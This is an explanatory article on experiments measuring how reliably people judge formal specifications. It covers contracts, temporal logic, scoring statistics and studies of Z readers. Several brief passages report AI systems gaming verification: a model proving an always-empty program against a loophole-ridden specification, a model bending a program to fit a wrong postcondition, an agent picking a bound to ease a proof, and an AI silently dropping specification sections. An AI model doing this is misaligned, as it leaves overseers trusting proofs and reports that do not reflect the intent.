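# User studies of how reliably people judge whether a formal specification is correct

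## What it means for a specification to be correct, and what a reader is asked to judge

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a program, a system or a theorem should satisfy. Engineers write specifications for programs so that a verification tool can try to prove that the program satisfies the specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. People call a program with such a proof "formally verified" or "proved correct". The second name slightly overstates the result, because the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the intent, meaning what the author or client wanted. The intent usually exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head, so a person has to read the specification and judge whether it matches. Since the 1990s researchers have run experiments to measure how reliably people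 do this.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which judges whether the specification matches the intent. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates the difference with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A specification has to state which one is meant, but a tool can verify a program against either, so the proof doesn't show whether the specification is the one the client wanted.

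The same problem arises in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement as typed, but a reader still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

### Contracts

For ordinary code, the specification is often a contract attached to one piece of code. The contract's precondition states what must hold before a function runs, and its postcondition states what must hold when the function returns. In the Java Modeling Language, a notation for contracts on Java code, preconditions follow the keyword `requires` and postconditions follow `ensures` (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, *Spec-Harness*, 2026). If the input satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition. For any other input, the contract allows any behaviour.

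Verified programs also contain invariants, which are properties that hold every time execution reaches a given point, such as the top of a loop. Furia, Poskitt and Tschannen (2015) point out in *The AutoProof Verifier* that loop invariants are strictly speaking redundant, although the prover usually cannot finish without them. A wrong loop invariant makes the proof fail but cannot cause a wrong program to be verified, because a sound verifier also checks the invariant. Class invariants, which describe when an object is in a consistent state, do belong to the specification.

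*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains language models to write verified programs, makes the same distinction when it audits their submissions. A model may add assertions inside a routine's body, since that is proof work, but it may not weaken a postcondition or add a precondition, because that changes the task.

### A sorting function

Suppose the intent is a function that sorts a list of integers into ascending order. The obvious postcondition is that the output r is in order, meaning r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j. Every correct sorting program satisfies this, but so does a program that always returns [1, 2, 3], or one that always returns the empty list, which has no two numbers that could be out of order. The specification is incomplete, meaning it allows some unintended behaviour. Many authors call such a specification too weak.

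Replacing ≤ with < requires the output to be strictly increasing. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3], which violates this postcondition because 3 is repeated. A specification that rejects some behaviour the intent allows is a false specification. A reader who tries only lists without repeated numbers will not find the error. The strict version is also incomplete, because it accepts the empty list as the output for any input.

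Both versions lack a clause requiring the output to rearrange the input, so that every integer occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. Furia and colleagues gave their students a sorting task whose contract has just these two parts, `is_sorted` and `is_permutation`. The permutation test converts both lists to bags, which record how often each element occurs but not where, and compares the bags. With both clauses, the only acceptable output for the input [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3].

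The specification has to count how many times each element occurs. If "the output has the same elements as the input" means only the same set of elements, [1, 3] passes even though it drops a duplicate. Even the full contract is complete only relative to an intent. If the function sorts customer records by age, the two clauses do not determine which of two forty-year-olds comes first, so the specification is incomplete for a client who expected ties to keep their original order.

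A contract is also useless if its preconditions can never be met. If a precondition requires the input list to have more than five elements and fewer than three, no list qualifies, so any program verifies. Three of the nine student groups in the course that Furia and colleagues describe accidentally wrote inconsistent specifications of this kind. One group added a precondition to the sorting routine which implied that no object owned the array, but the invariant of the surrounding class made each instance the owner of its array, so the routine verified vacuously.

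In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs and proofs from formal specifications. One specification described a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be sorted, and it required that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list and proved that it met this specification, which looks correct on reading. For the empty list, "x is in the result" and "x occurs once in the result" are both false for every x, so the two sides of the "exactly when" always agree. The fix is to require that x be in the result exactly when x is in the input, and to require separately that nothing occur twice in the result.

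### How each error comes to light

The table sets out what a verifier can prove for each version of the sorting contract.

| Contract | A correct sorting program | A program that always returns the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Output in order | provable | provable |
| Output strictly increasing | not provable | provable |
| Output in order and a rearrangement of the input | provable | not provable |
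| Output strictly increasing and a rearrangement of the input | not provable | not provable |
| Contradictory precondition, any postcondition | provable | provable |

People usually notice a false postcondition, because the proof of a correct program fails and somebody has to find out why. But Furia and colleagues note that a failed proof may mean either that the program doesn't match its specification or only that the prover needs more hints, and users can find it hard to tell which.

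In the extreme case, a contract demands an impossible output and no program can satisfy it, whereas every program satisfies a contract with an impossible precondition. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, found an impossible output demand in the contract of a function that converts characters to bits. One requirement was that the function return nothing for any character code between those of "9" and "A". Another was that it return a value for the padding character "=", whose code lies in that range. GPT-5.5 flagged the conflict by proving that the two requirements could not both hold.

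An incomplete specification produces no failed proof to investigate, because the correct program verifies against it, as would many wrong ones. Misu and colleagues show a contract that a language model wrote, and the verifier accepted, for a method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

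That precondition is too strong, which makes the contract incomplete rather than false. The contract requires nothing for the excluded inputs, so it is easier to prove. In one example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote "less than" instead of "at most" in a precondition, which excluded a valid boundary value. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) presents a Lean theorem, proved by an AI agent, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem holds for data under one gibibyte, a bound the agent chose because it was enough to complete the proof. It would also hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that anything gets compressed or that the format is right. To check that, the project ran the compression library's existing tests.

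Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications written by language models and older inference tools, and 22.7% of them had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both held on most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. The models were not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better, but a verifier can accept a weak specification whoever writes it. Simple filters can catch the cruder cases. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes requiring at least one postcondition that refers to a separately defined predicate, but acknowledges that a predicate defined as always true would still get through.

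A false postcondition usually blocks the proof, but it may not when one model writes both the program and the proof. If the postcondition wrongly requires the output to be "strictly increasing", for example, the model can make the program drop repeated numbers. *AuXSpec* (2026) pairs each logical postcondition with an executable test and a theorem that the two agree. That theorem can still be proved when both are wrong, because a test that implements a wrong postcondition agrees with it. Human reviewers compared the postconditions with the problem descriptions. Fourteen specification errors turned up in the test problems, and in nine of them the theorem had already been proved for the wrong specification.

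Authors use different terms. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, say "correct" where Lahiri says "sound". Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, call a postcondition incorrect if it fails on at least one pair of input and output that the function's description allows, that is, if it is false in the sense used here. "Correct" in these papers therefore means only "not false", so the trivial postcondition `true` is correct. Zhang and Zhai add that a function has no single canonical specification, since many differently worded postconditions can express the same property. A reviewer therefore cannot simply compare the text with a model answer.

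### Reading the specification instead of the code

For decades, mainly specialists worried about whether a specification was correct, because few programs had proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, and predicts that language models will make such work far cheaper. They have since done so. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a five-week project in which one researcher directed a small group of AI agents working on everything from application code to a processor design, and no person reviewed any of the proofs.

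Reading model-written code has become the slow step. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing a generated implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. Several authors therefore propose that people review the specification and have a prover check the code against it. Kleppmann imagines programmers ignoring AI-written code the way they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. Lahiri expects specifications to become the main interface between what people want and what machines do. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) tried the idea on an online-banking simulation. Nobody read the code line by line, and confidence rested on review of the specification, the proof of one central invariant and checks at run time. The simulation behaved as expected, but the paper offers this only as case-study evidence. It also reports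 that once specifications ran past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped sections.

Models now write the specifications too. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean the automatic translation of an informal request into checkable specifications, which leaves a person to approve a statement they didn't write. Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and proposes automatic scores and small test cases to make it easier. For one of the scores, somebody still has to supply tests with correct outputs. Those outputs are then altered, and the score counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

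All these proposals assume that people can review specifications. The reviewer has to spot any wanted behaviour that the specification excludes, which one counterexample like [3, 1, 3] is enough to show. The reviewer also has to spot any unwanted behaviour that it allows, which means imagining a wrong program that nobody has written. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software issues, gives these jobs to separate AI agents. One tries to write a wrong implementation that still verifies, and another looks for a scenario in which the specification doesn't match the request. A person reading a contract on a screen has to do both jobs, often without running anything. Kaufman and colleagues, who set out to test whether programmers can review postconditions written by language models, found the assumption that they can "largely unexamined".

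## How an experiment can measure whether readers understand a specification

To test that assumption, an experimenter needs a task with a known right answer and a scoring method that distinguishes readers who understand a specification from those who tend to accept whatever they are shown. Studies differ so much in both that their headline percentages are hard to compare directly.

### From reading a symbol to judging a specification

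Several studies use temporal logic, which describes traces, the sequences of states that a system passes through. For example, the linear temporal logic (LTL) formula `Shut until Stopped` could specify how a lift behaves, where "Shut" means that the door is shut and "Stopped" means that the lift is standing still. The formula requires the lift to stand still at some moment and the door to be shut at every moment before that. An experimenter could ask five kinds of question about this formula, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

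| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a symbol | In the notation `Shut U Stopped`, what does U mean? | "Until" |
| Translate into English | What does the formula require? | The lift stands still at some point, and the door is shut at every moment before that |
| Check one trace | The lift travels for ever with its door shut. Does this satisfy the formula? | No, the lift has to stop |
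| Draw a consequence | Must the door be shut at the first moment? | No, the lift may start out standing still with its door open |
| Judge against the intent | The door should never be open while the lift moves. Does the formula guarantee this? | No |

The last answer is "no" because the formula requires nothing after the first stop, so the lift can open its door at the third floor and move off with the door still open. The formula also rejects a lift that travels forever with its door shut, which is safe. It is therefore incomplete and false. The correct formula would have been `always (Shut or Stopped)`.

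People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A reader who translates the formula as "the door is shut until the lift has stopped" has only copied its words into English, and may not know that the formula requires the lift to stop. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers in *Little Tricky Logic*, and added questions about traces after the first round partly because of answers like this. They call evaluating a formula and writing one "related, but not equivalent, skills". In their second round, students got 23% of translations from LTL into English wrong, compared with 47% of translations from English into LTL.

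A question about a trace gives the reader the behaviour to check, whereas someone judging a specification against an intent has to think of the bad trace unaided. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked people whether a specification guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. They suspect that participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped there. Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle, since participants did not answer significantly better when every symbol was put into English.

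The same drop shows up within a single notation. Siu and colleagues cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students taking a specification course read Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Reporting only the figure for symbols could make the notation seem easier to understand than the other two results suggest.

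Some studies ask for opinions instead of setting questions with right answers. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write contracts for existing programs. In its study, 17 graduate students rated contracts from 1 to 5 on how well they captured what the program was meant to do, and the system's contracts scored about as well as the reference ones. But a contract with a missing clause can look fine, so a high rating is weak evidence that the contract is right. People also don't always judge better with the version they prefer. In the capture-the-flag study, participants tended to prefer the English version but did no better with it.

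### Telling a slip from a misconception

A wrong answer may come from a wrong belief about the notation, or from tiredness, a misread question or a slip in marking the answer. Physics teachers long ago faced the problem of telling such causes apart, and Greenman and colleagues credit David Hestenes with the concept inventory, a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matches a particular misconception. For example, if some children think that × means addition, the options for 4 × 3 should include 7, because a child who picks 7 has probably added, while a wrong answer such as 11 could have many causes.

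Wrong answers about the lift formula can also suggest what a reader misunderstands. A reader who accepts the trace in which the lift never stops probably thinks "until" doesn't require the second condition to ever become true. A reader who rejects a trace in which the door is still shut when the lift stops probably thinks the first condition has to end when the second becomes true. Greenman and colleagues found both beliefs among their participants.

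The wrong options are hard to find because experts are bad at guessing what novices get wrong. Greenman and colleagues therefore had students write questions for one another in Quizius, a system that showed a question more often if students were already disagreeing about it. This first round suggested 15 misconceptions, and later rounds eliminated some of them. In the last round, students explained their reasoning aloud, which is slow but separates slips from misconceptions better than ticking a box does.

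The resulting test questions are a step toward a concept inventory, but Greenman and colleagues do not guarantee that each wrong answer maps to exactly one misconception. People can also answer correctly despite a misconception. For example, `(x until y) and eventually y` is a correct formula for "x until y", but the redundant second half suggests that the person who wrote it doesn't know "until" already requires y to eventually hold.

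### Where the right answers come from

As Lahiri argues, only the user can say whether a specification matches their intent. This makes it hard for an experimenter to mark participants' answers, so experimenters usually write down the intent themselves and treat it as settled.

If the intent can be written formally, a machine can mark the answers. A model checker, which searches all the states a system can reach, can decide whether every permitted trace meets the formal intent and produce a trace that doesn't, if there is one. Greenman and colleagues automatically marked many of their students' formulas by meaning, so an unusual formula counted as right if it was equivalent to the reference. Someone still has to make sure the reference is right, which takes the same kind of judgment the experiment tests.

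A counterexample is equally firm evidence for the label "incorrect". One function in Kaufman and Murali's experiment returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1], but the incorrect postcondition requires [1, 1]. The label "correct" is less secure because it means that no counterexample exists. For this label, the experiment relied on an earlier evaluation of the postconditions and on three authors reading each one independently.

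Where the intent is a theorem in a textbook or a paragraph of English, experimenters may have to treat most experts' answer as the correct one. They then usually report how often the experts agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two of the LTL researchers reached 0.91 when they sorted students' errors into types, but they note that a high score shows only that the two had aligned their biases. If most experts miss an error in a specification, experimenters who go by the majority will mark an expert who caught it as wrong.

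All these methods work better when the intent is clear, so experimenters make it clearer than it usually is in practice. Kaufman and Murali told participants to assume that the code they saw was right, and dropped three functions whose requirements were ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues used the sentence "Blue will turn on" to mean that a blue light would be on now or later, but some students sensibly read it as describing a light that goes from off to on, and wrote a formula for that. In the second round, eighteen answers were right for an unintended reading of this sort. The next round, with reworded questions, had one such answer, though it also had fewer and more experienced participants.

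Tidying up like this is fair to participants, and without it a wrong answer would be hard to interpret. But it removes a source of error that real reviewers face, so a reviewer working from a vague request may well do worse than the experiments suggest.

Controls can also check that people are reading the specification at all. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan to compare five specifications written in Lean with the same five in a less familiar language, CTT. Somebody other than the author will write the questions from the plain-English intent, and an independent person will check that the two specifications in each pair state the same property. Each pair gets one trap question that the specification doesn't answer. The plan also includes a specification with one deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory of what such a specification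 normally contains. The paper acknowledges that engineers and language models have probably read far more Lean than CTT, a confound that trap questions can't remove.

### What a percentage correct can hide

Suppose a reviewer accepts 75% of correct specifications and 50% of incorrect ones, close to the 74% and 51% that Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted. The reviewer then correctly rejects 50% of the incorrect specifications, so their score on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect specifications is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%. This score depends on both the reviewer's ability to tell correct specifications from incorrect ones and their general tendency to accept specifications.

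Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that each specification gives the reader an impression of how right it looks, and that the reader accepts whatever falls above some threshold. The impressions form a bell curve for incorrect specifications and another of the same width, shifted upwards, for correct ones. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. To calculate it, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it:

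d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.50) = 0.67 − 0 = 0.67

A reviewer who can't tell correct from incorrect has a d′ of 0, and one who accepts 95% of correct specifications and 5% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 3.3. The threshold gives the acceptance bias, c:

c = −½ × [z(0.75) + z(0.50)] = −0.34

A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting. With the same sensitivity and no bias, this reviewer would accept 63% of correct specifications and 37% of incorrect ones. Overall accuracy would hardly change, from 62.5% to 63%, even though the reviewer would accept about a quarter fewer of the incorrect specifications.

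The mix of items matters even more. The table gives the raw scores of the biased reviewer and of someone who accepts every item without reading it.

| Share of correct specifications in the test | Biased reviewer | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 20% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% |

If four in five specifications are correct, someone who accepts them all without reading can outscore someone who reads them. Experimenters therefore tend to use equal numbers of correct and incorrect specifications and to report accuracy on each separately. But an even mix is unrealistic. Siu and colleagues point out that their participants did not know how often specifications in the game were valid, whereas somebody who works with a real system forms an expectation. Nobody knows how that expectation interacts with acceptance bias.

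The number of answer options also affects the score. Random guessing gives 50% with two options and 33% with three. A common correction is (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate), which turns 62.5% into 25% on a two-option test and 44% on a three-option one. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, which people with an acceptance bias don't do. In the capture-the-flag study, participants chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid". They averaged 45%, which is better than random guessing but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by always answering "valid", since half the specifications were valid.

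### How many errors survive a second reviewer

A team that relies on review needs to know what percentage of the accepted specifications are wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 100 specifications are wrong, and that a reviewer accepts 60 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 10 of the 70 accepted specifications, or 14.3%, are wrong. If a second reviewer, who accepts correct and wrong specifications at the same rates, judges those 70 independently, they will accept 45 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, so 10% of the specifications accepted by both reviewers are wrong.

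Each review multiplies the odds that an accepted specification is wrong by 0.50 / 0.75, or two thirds. Eight reviewers are needed to bring those odds below 1%, and together they would also reject 90% of the correct specifications.

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a wrong specification that fooled the first reviewer is no more likely than any other wrong one to fool the second. Separating the reviewers doesn't ensure this, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Only 10% of Kaufman and Murali's participants caught the wrong postcondition for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, while 82% caught the wrong one for a function that matches parentheses.

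Suppose half of the wrong specifications are hard to spot, so that 90% of reviewers accept them, while only 10% accept the other half. The average is still 50%, and the first reviewer again accepts 10 of the 20. Nine of those are hard to spot, so the second reviewer accepts about 8 of the 10. If the second reviewer rejects a quarter of the correct specifications as before, 45 correct and 8.2 wrong ones remain, so 15.4% of the accepted specifications are wrong, slightly more than after the first review. The effect will usually be milder in real cases, since correct specifications vary in difficulty too, but the earlier estimate of 10% wrong is optimistic.

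### Confidence, and many answers from one person

A reviewer who is often wrong does less damage if they know when they are unsure and ask for help. To measure calibration properly, an experimenter asks for a probability with each answer and compares these probabilities with how often the answers are right. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. If the reviewer from the example says "80%" every time and is right 62.5% of the time, they are overconfident by 17.5 points. Saying "62.5%" every time would make them perfectly calibrated, but their confidence would not help anyone decide which specifications to check again.

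Most studies use rating scales instead. Kaufman and Murali asked for confidence from 0 to 5, and Siu and colleagues used five steps from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Such ratings can show whether people feel surer when they are right, but not exactly how overconfident they are, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. To test whether people felt surer when they were right, Siu and colleagues averaged each person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so that each person counted once. The difference was statistically detectable but less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

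Counting each person once matters because several answers from one person are not independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them carry about as much information about the average reader as 3.6 answers from different people. Answers to the same difficult item are also correlated, because people tend to get it wrong. An analysis that ignores these correlations will produce statistically significant results too easily.

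Mixed-effects models deal with it by giving each person and each item a term of their own:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of the condition + this person's ability + this item's easiness

Kaufman and Murali fitted models of this kind to roughly 700 answers from 86 people. Siu and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on their 1,860 answers and found that level of education was significant (p = 0.014). When they correlated education with one score for each of the 62 participants, education was not significant (p = 0.079). The regression also adjusted for other factors, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the second is safer to rely on for judging whether education helps.

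### Who the participants stand for

Experiments need people who will spend an hour reading formulas, and students are the easiest to find. Greenman and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that students are the next generation of software professionals, and many of theirs already had job offers. Students are a reasonable choice for studying how newcomers read a notation, but we can learn little from them about somebody who has written specifications for ten years. Such people are scarce even in large companies. When Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) planned a study of engineers at Bosch in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, they thought it ambitious to find 30 to 40 who knew formal methods.

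Recruiting paid volunteers lets a study include people with no training, whose results matter if ordinary users are supposed to check their own robots. Pay also affects effort. Siu and colleagues paid $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, with a bonus for the best score. Kaufman and Murali gave everyone a $12 gift card and excluded people who failed attention checks. Participants in both studies had far less at stake than someone approving a specification for a real machine.

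People's ratings of their own expertise are unreliable. Some of the capture-the-flag participants thought that everyday arithmetic counted as knowledge of formal logic, so the researchers read their explanations and lowered some ratings. Greenman and colleagues did not ask for ratings. They worried that asking at the start would lower people's confidence, and that answers given at the end would reflect how well people thought they had just done.

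Even a sound measure of expertise doesn't show that training makes people better. An experiment Sobel and Clarkson published in 2002 had this problem, though it tested writing specifications rather than reading them. Students, mostly in pairs, programmed a lift simulation. Six teams had taken a voluntary formal methods curriculum and wrote formal specifications, and 11 teams had not. All six formal teams passed all six test cases, but only five of the other 11 did. If the training had made no difference, all six failing teams would have fallen in the second group by chance only about 4% of the time. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis had caused the better programs.

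Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on “Formal Methods Application”*, replied that the students had chosen their own groups. The two groups had similar scores on a college entrance test, but the formal group had volunteered for harder courses and extra class hours. One of its members, Clarkson, became an author of the original paper. On a set of analytic questions from a graduate admissions exam, the formal group got 36% more right than the average final-year student, a gap Berry and Tichy thought the training alone was unlikely to explain. Students in the formal group also knew they were in a trial, which can make people try harder (the Hawthorne effect).

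Nobody had recorded what the other teams did, and none of them handed in a design, so the experiment may have compared planning of any kind with no planning. Six test cases are also very few for a lift scheduler. Berry and Tichy suggested generating many at random and comparing each program's output with a trusted program's. Their main remedy was to teach everybody formal methods and then, just before the task, choose at random which teams would use them.

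*Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"* (Sobel and Clarkson, 2003) argued that many of the supposed faults rested on misunderstandings and that others are inherent in an educational experiment. Berry and Tichy had already accepted that a university can't force students to take a course. But letting students choose is still a flaw, even if it was unavoidable, because the better students may have chosen the harder course.

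The same doubt applies to any comparison of expert and novice readers. Siu and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.28) between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy, but people who enjoy logic puzzles may be both more likely to learn formal methods and better at reading specifications. Experimenters can randomly assign the notation, the explanation or the order of the items, but not ten years of experience.

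Testing the same people twice avoids differences between groups but lets them learn from the first test. The Bosch plan has engineers study the raw output of a model checker first and an explained version afterwards, with no control group, so any improvement could come from practice. In *On the Maintenance Costs of Formal Software Requirements Specifications*, Kwan (2005) had one person specify each of two problems twice, in a different language each time, and found a strong learning effect whichever language came first. On one problem the second attempt took longer but was better, and on the other it was faster and equally good. For this reason, ter Beek and Ferrari (2022) suggest in *Empirical Formal Methods* that different people use each tool, though this requires more participants.

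Longer tests would give more data per person, but people get tired. In Kaufman and Murali's pilot, participants began to lose attention after ten items, so the experiment stopped at ten. Half the items were incorrect, so each person had about five errors to catch. That is enough to estimate how well programmers do on average, but far too few to determine whether one person's high score reflects skill or luck.

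## Reasoning errors made by trained readers of Z

Between 1996 and 1998 Rick Vinter, Martin Loomes and Diana Kornbrot of the University of Hertfordshire tested whether people trained in Z reason better about exact symbols than about English prose, as supporters of formal methods have often argued. Psychologists had already shown that people make predictable mistakes with words such as "if", "or", "not" and "all". In *Transfer of non-logical tendencies to formal reasoning*, Vinter (1996) warned that the same mistakes might carry over into formal notation. If they do, a reviewer who knows what every symbol in a specification means can still be wrong about what the specification requires.

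### Mistakes with "if"

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known demonstration, a card puzzle, in 1966. Each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the four visible faces show 3, 8, blue and red. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is blue". The correct choice is 8 and red, because only an even number paired with another colour would break the rule. Most people pick 8 alone or 8 and blue, but the blue card can't break the rule whatever number is on its back.

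One explanation is matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. If the rule is changed to "if even, then not blue", people still tend to pick 8 and blue, which is now the correct choice. The rule's content also matters. People usually solve the puzzle when the rule is a social one, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, and their job is to catch anyone breaking it.

The main Z experiment on "if" used a simpler task, in which readers were given a rule and a fact and had to say what follows. An example of such a rule is "if a book is overdue, its borrower is blocked".

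| Inference | Fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The book is overdue | The borrower is blocked | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The borrower is not blocked | The book is not overdue | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The book is not overdue | The borrower is not blocked | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The borrower is blocked | The book is overdue | No |

The last two inferences are fallacies because the library may also block people for other reasons, such as unpaid fines. Anyone who accepts them is reading "if" as "if and only if". This is a serious mistake in a reviewer. If the library wants to block only people with overdue books, the rule is incomplete, since it would let the library block everybody. A reader who commits either fallacy will think the rule already forbids blocking anyone else.

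Ordinary speech encourages the mistake. A child told "if you tidy your room, you can go out" rightly infers that they can't go out if they don't tidy it. But in logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, whether or not its second half is true. Inglis and Simpson (2009) cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's observation that people don't generally use "if" this way in daily life.

Negation also causes errors. In *Modus Tollens, Modus Shmollens*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert told people that if a soup tastes like garlic, there is garlic in it, and that Carole had told Didier there was no garlic in the soup. It follows that the soup doesn't taste like garlic, but most people concluded that it does. Their explanation is that people seldom deny something unless there was some reason to believe it. A "not" in a formula doesn't imply such a reason, so anyone who read a specification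 this way would be misled.

### One item, step by step

Z organises formulas into named boxes called schemas. The schema for an operation relates the values of variables before the operation to their values afterwards, which carry a prime, so `colour` is the colour before and `colour′` the colour after. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then". One item in the experiment used the following schema, slightly simplified here:

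```
SetColour
    shape and colour, before and after
    ------------------------------------
    (shape = circle) ⇒ (colour′ ≠ blue)
    shape′ = shape
```

Participants learned that the colour was not blue after the operation and had to say what they could conclude about the shape before it. They could answer that the shape was not a rectangle, that it was a circle, that it was not a circle, or "nothing".

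The right answer is "nothing", because the shape could have been either a circle or a rectangle. The rule restricts only what happens to circles. If the shape was a rectangle and the colour became red, `shape = circle` is false, so the implication holds whatever the colour is, and the last line holds as long as the shape stays a rectangle. A circle that turned red would also satisfy the schema. Readers may be tempted to answer that the shape was a circle, because the rule connects circles with colours other than blue and the colour is not blue. If the colour had been blue, they could have concluded that the shape was not a circle.

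Another group saw the same logical problem in a specification for a nuclear reactor. Its rule was `coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)`, where ¬ means "not" and the exclamation mark labels an output. These participants learned that the status was not "Ok" and had to say what followed about the temperature. The correct answer is again "nothing", but a counterexample is easier to think of here, such as a failed pump in a reactor that is still cool.

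### What trained readers got wrong

*Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) describes the researchers' first study, a small pilot that covered reading, writing, understanding, translating and reasoning. The participants were experienced software engineers who knew that the researchers were studying their reasoning errors, yet they all mistranslated one short Z formula into English in the same way.

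Later, larger experiments tested reasoning with "if", "and", "or" and the quantifiers "all" and "some". Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, report that 120 people took part: 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 professionals from software companies. They had used Z for 4.6 years on average, and 110 had studied formal logic. 31 rated themselves as novices, 54 as proficient and 35 as experts. They worked unsupervised and without time pressure.

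In the experiment on "if", 20 people saw abstract items about shapes and colours, and another 20 saw realistic ones about topics such as libraries, flight reservations and missiles. Everyone answered 16 questions, which combined the four inferences with every arrangement of negated and plain terms. About 85% of all answers were right, compared with 98% for modus ponens and 83% for modus tollens.

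The paper lists 73% correct for the fallacy of denying the antecedent and 85% for affirming the consequent, but it has probably swapped the two figures. Its discussion describes affirming the consequent as the hardest inference, with up to 45% of participants making this error, against up to 30% for denying the antecedent. The statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to the same answers also makes this inference the hardest. The 45% figure is nine people out of 20 on a single item, so the true rate for readers like these could plausibly be between about 26% and 66%.

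Many of the wrong answers matched errors that psychologists had found in reasoning with ordinary language. Participants with abstract items showed signs of matching bias on both fallacies, and of preferring conclusions that contained a "not". But negation made little difference to overall accuracy, which ranged from 81% for "if not p, then q" to 88% for "if p, then not q".

Realistic content seemed to help more, since participants with realistic items got 90% right, compared with 79% for those with abstract items. But the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the scores suggest. In their analysis of variance, Vinter and colleagues reported a significant effect of inference type and a barely significant interaction between inference type and content, but no significant effect of content alone. In the other experiments, the abstract group did better on many tasks.

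Realism could plausibly either help or hinder reasoning. Knowing about reactors helps a reader think of a failed pump, but it can also lead the reader to accept a conclusion because it is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. Vinter and colleagues saw signs of both effects in the realistic group. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, had also found in preliminary experiments that changing how realistic or believable a specification was could make reasoning significantly better or worse. A reviewer who knows the intent well may therefore read it into a formula that doesn't express it, and descriptive variable names could make this easier.

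*A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) found that few of the everyday errors with "and" and "or" carried over to formal notation, and concluded that the notation had helped. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997), by the same researchers, found that many everyday errors with quantifiers did carry over. Its tasks used syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements about groups. A typical invalid one is "every administrator is a user, and some users are guests, so some administrators are guests". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the guests might all be users who are not administrators.

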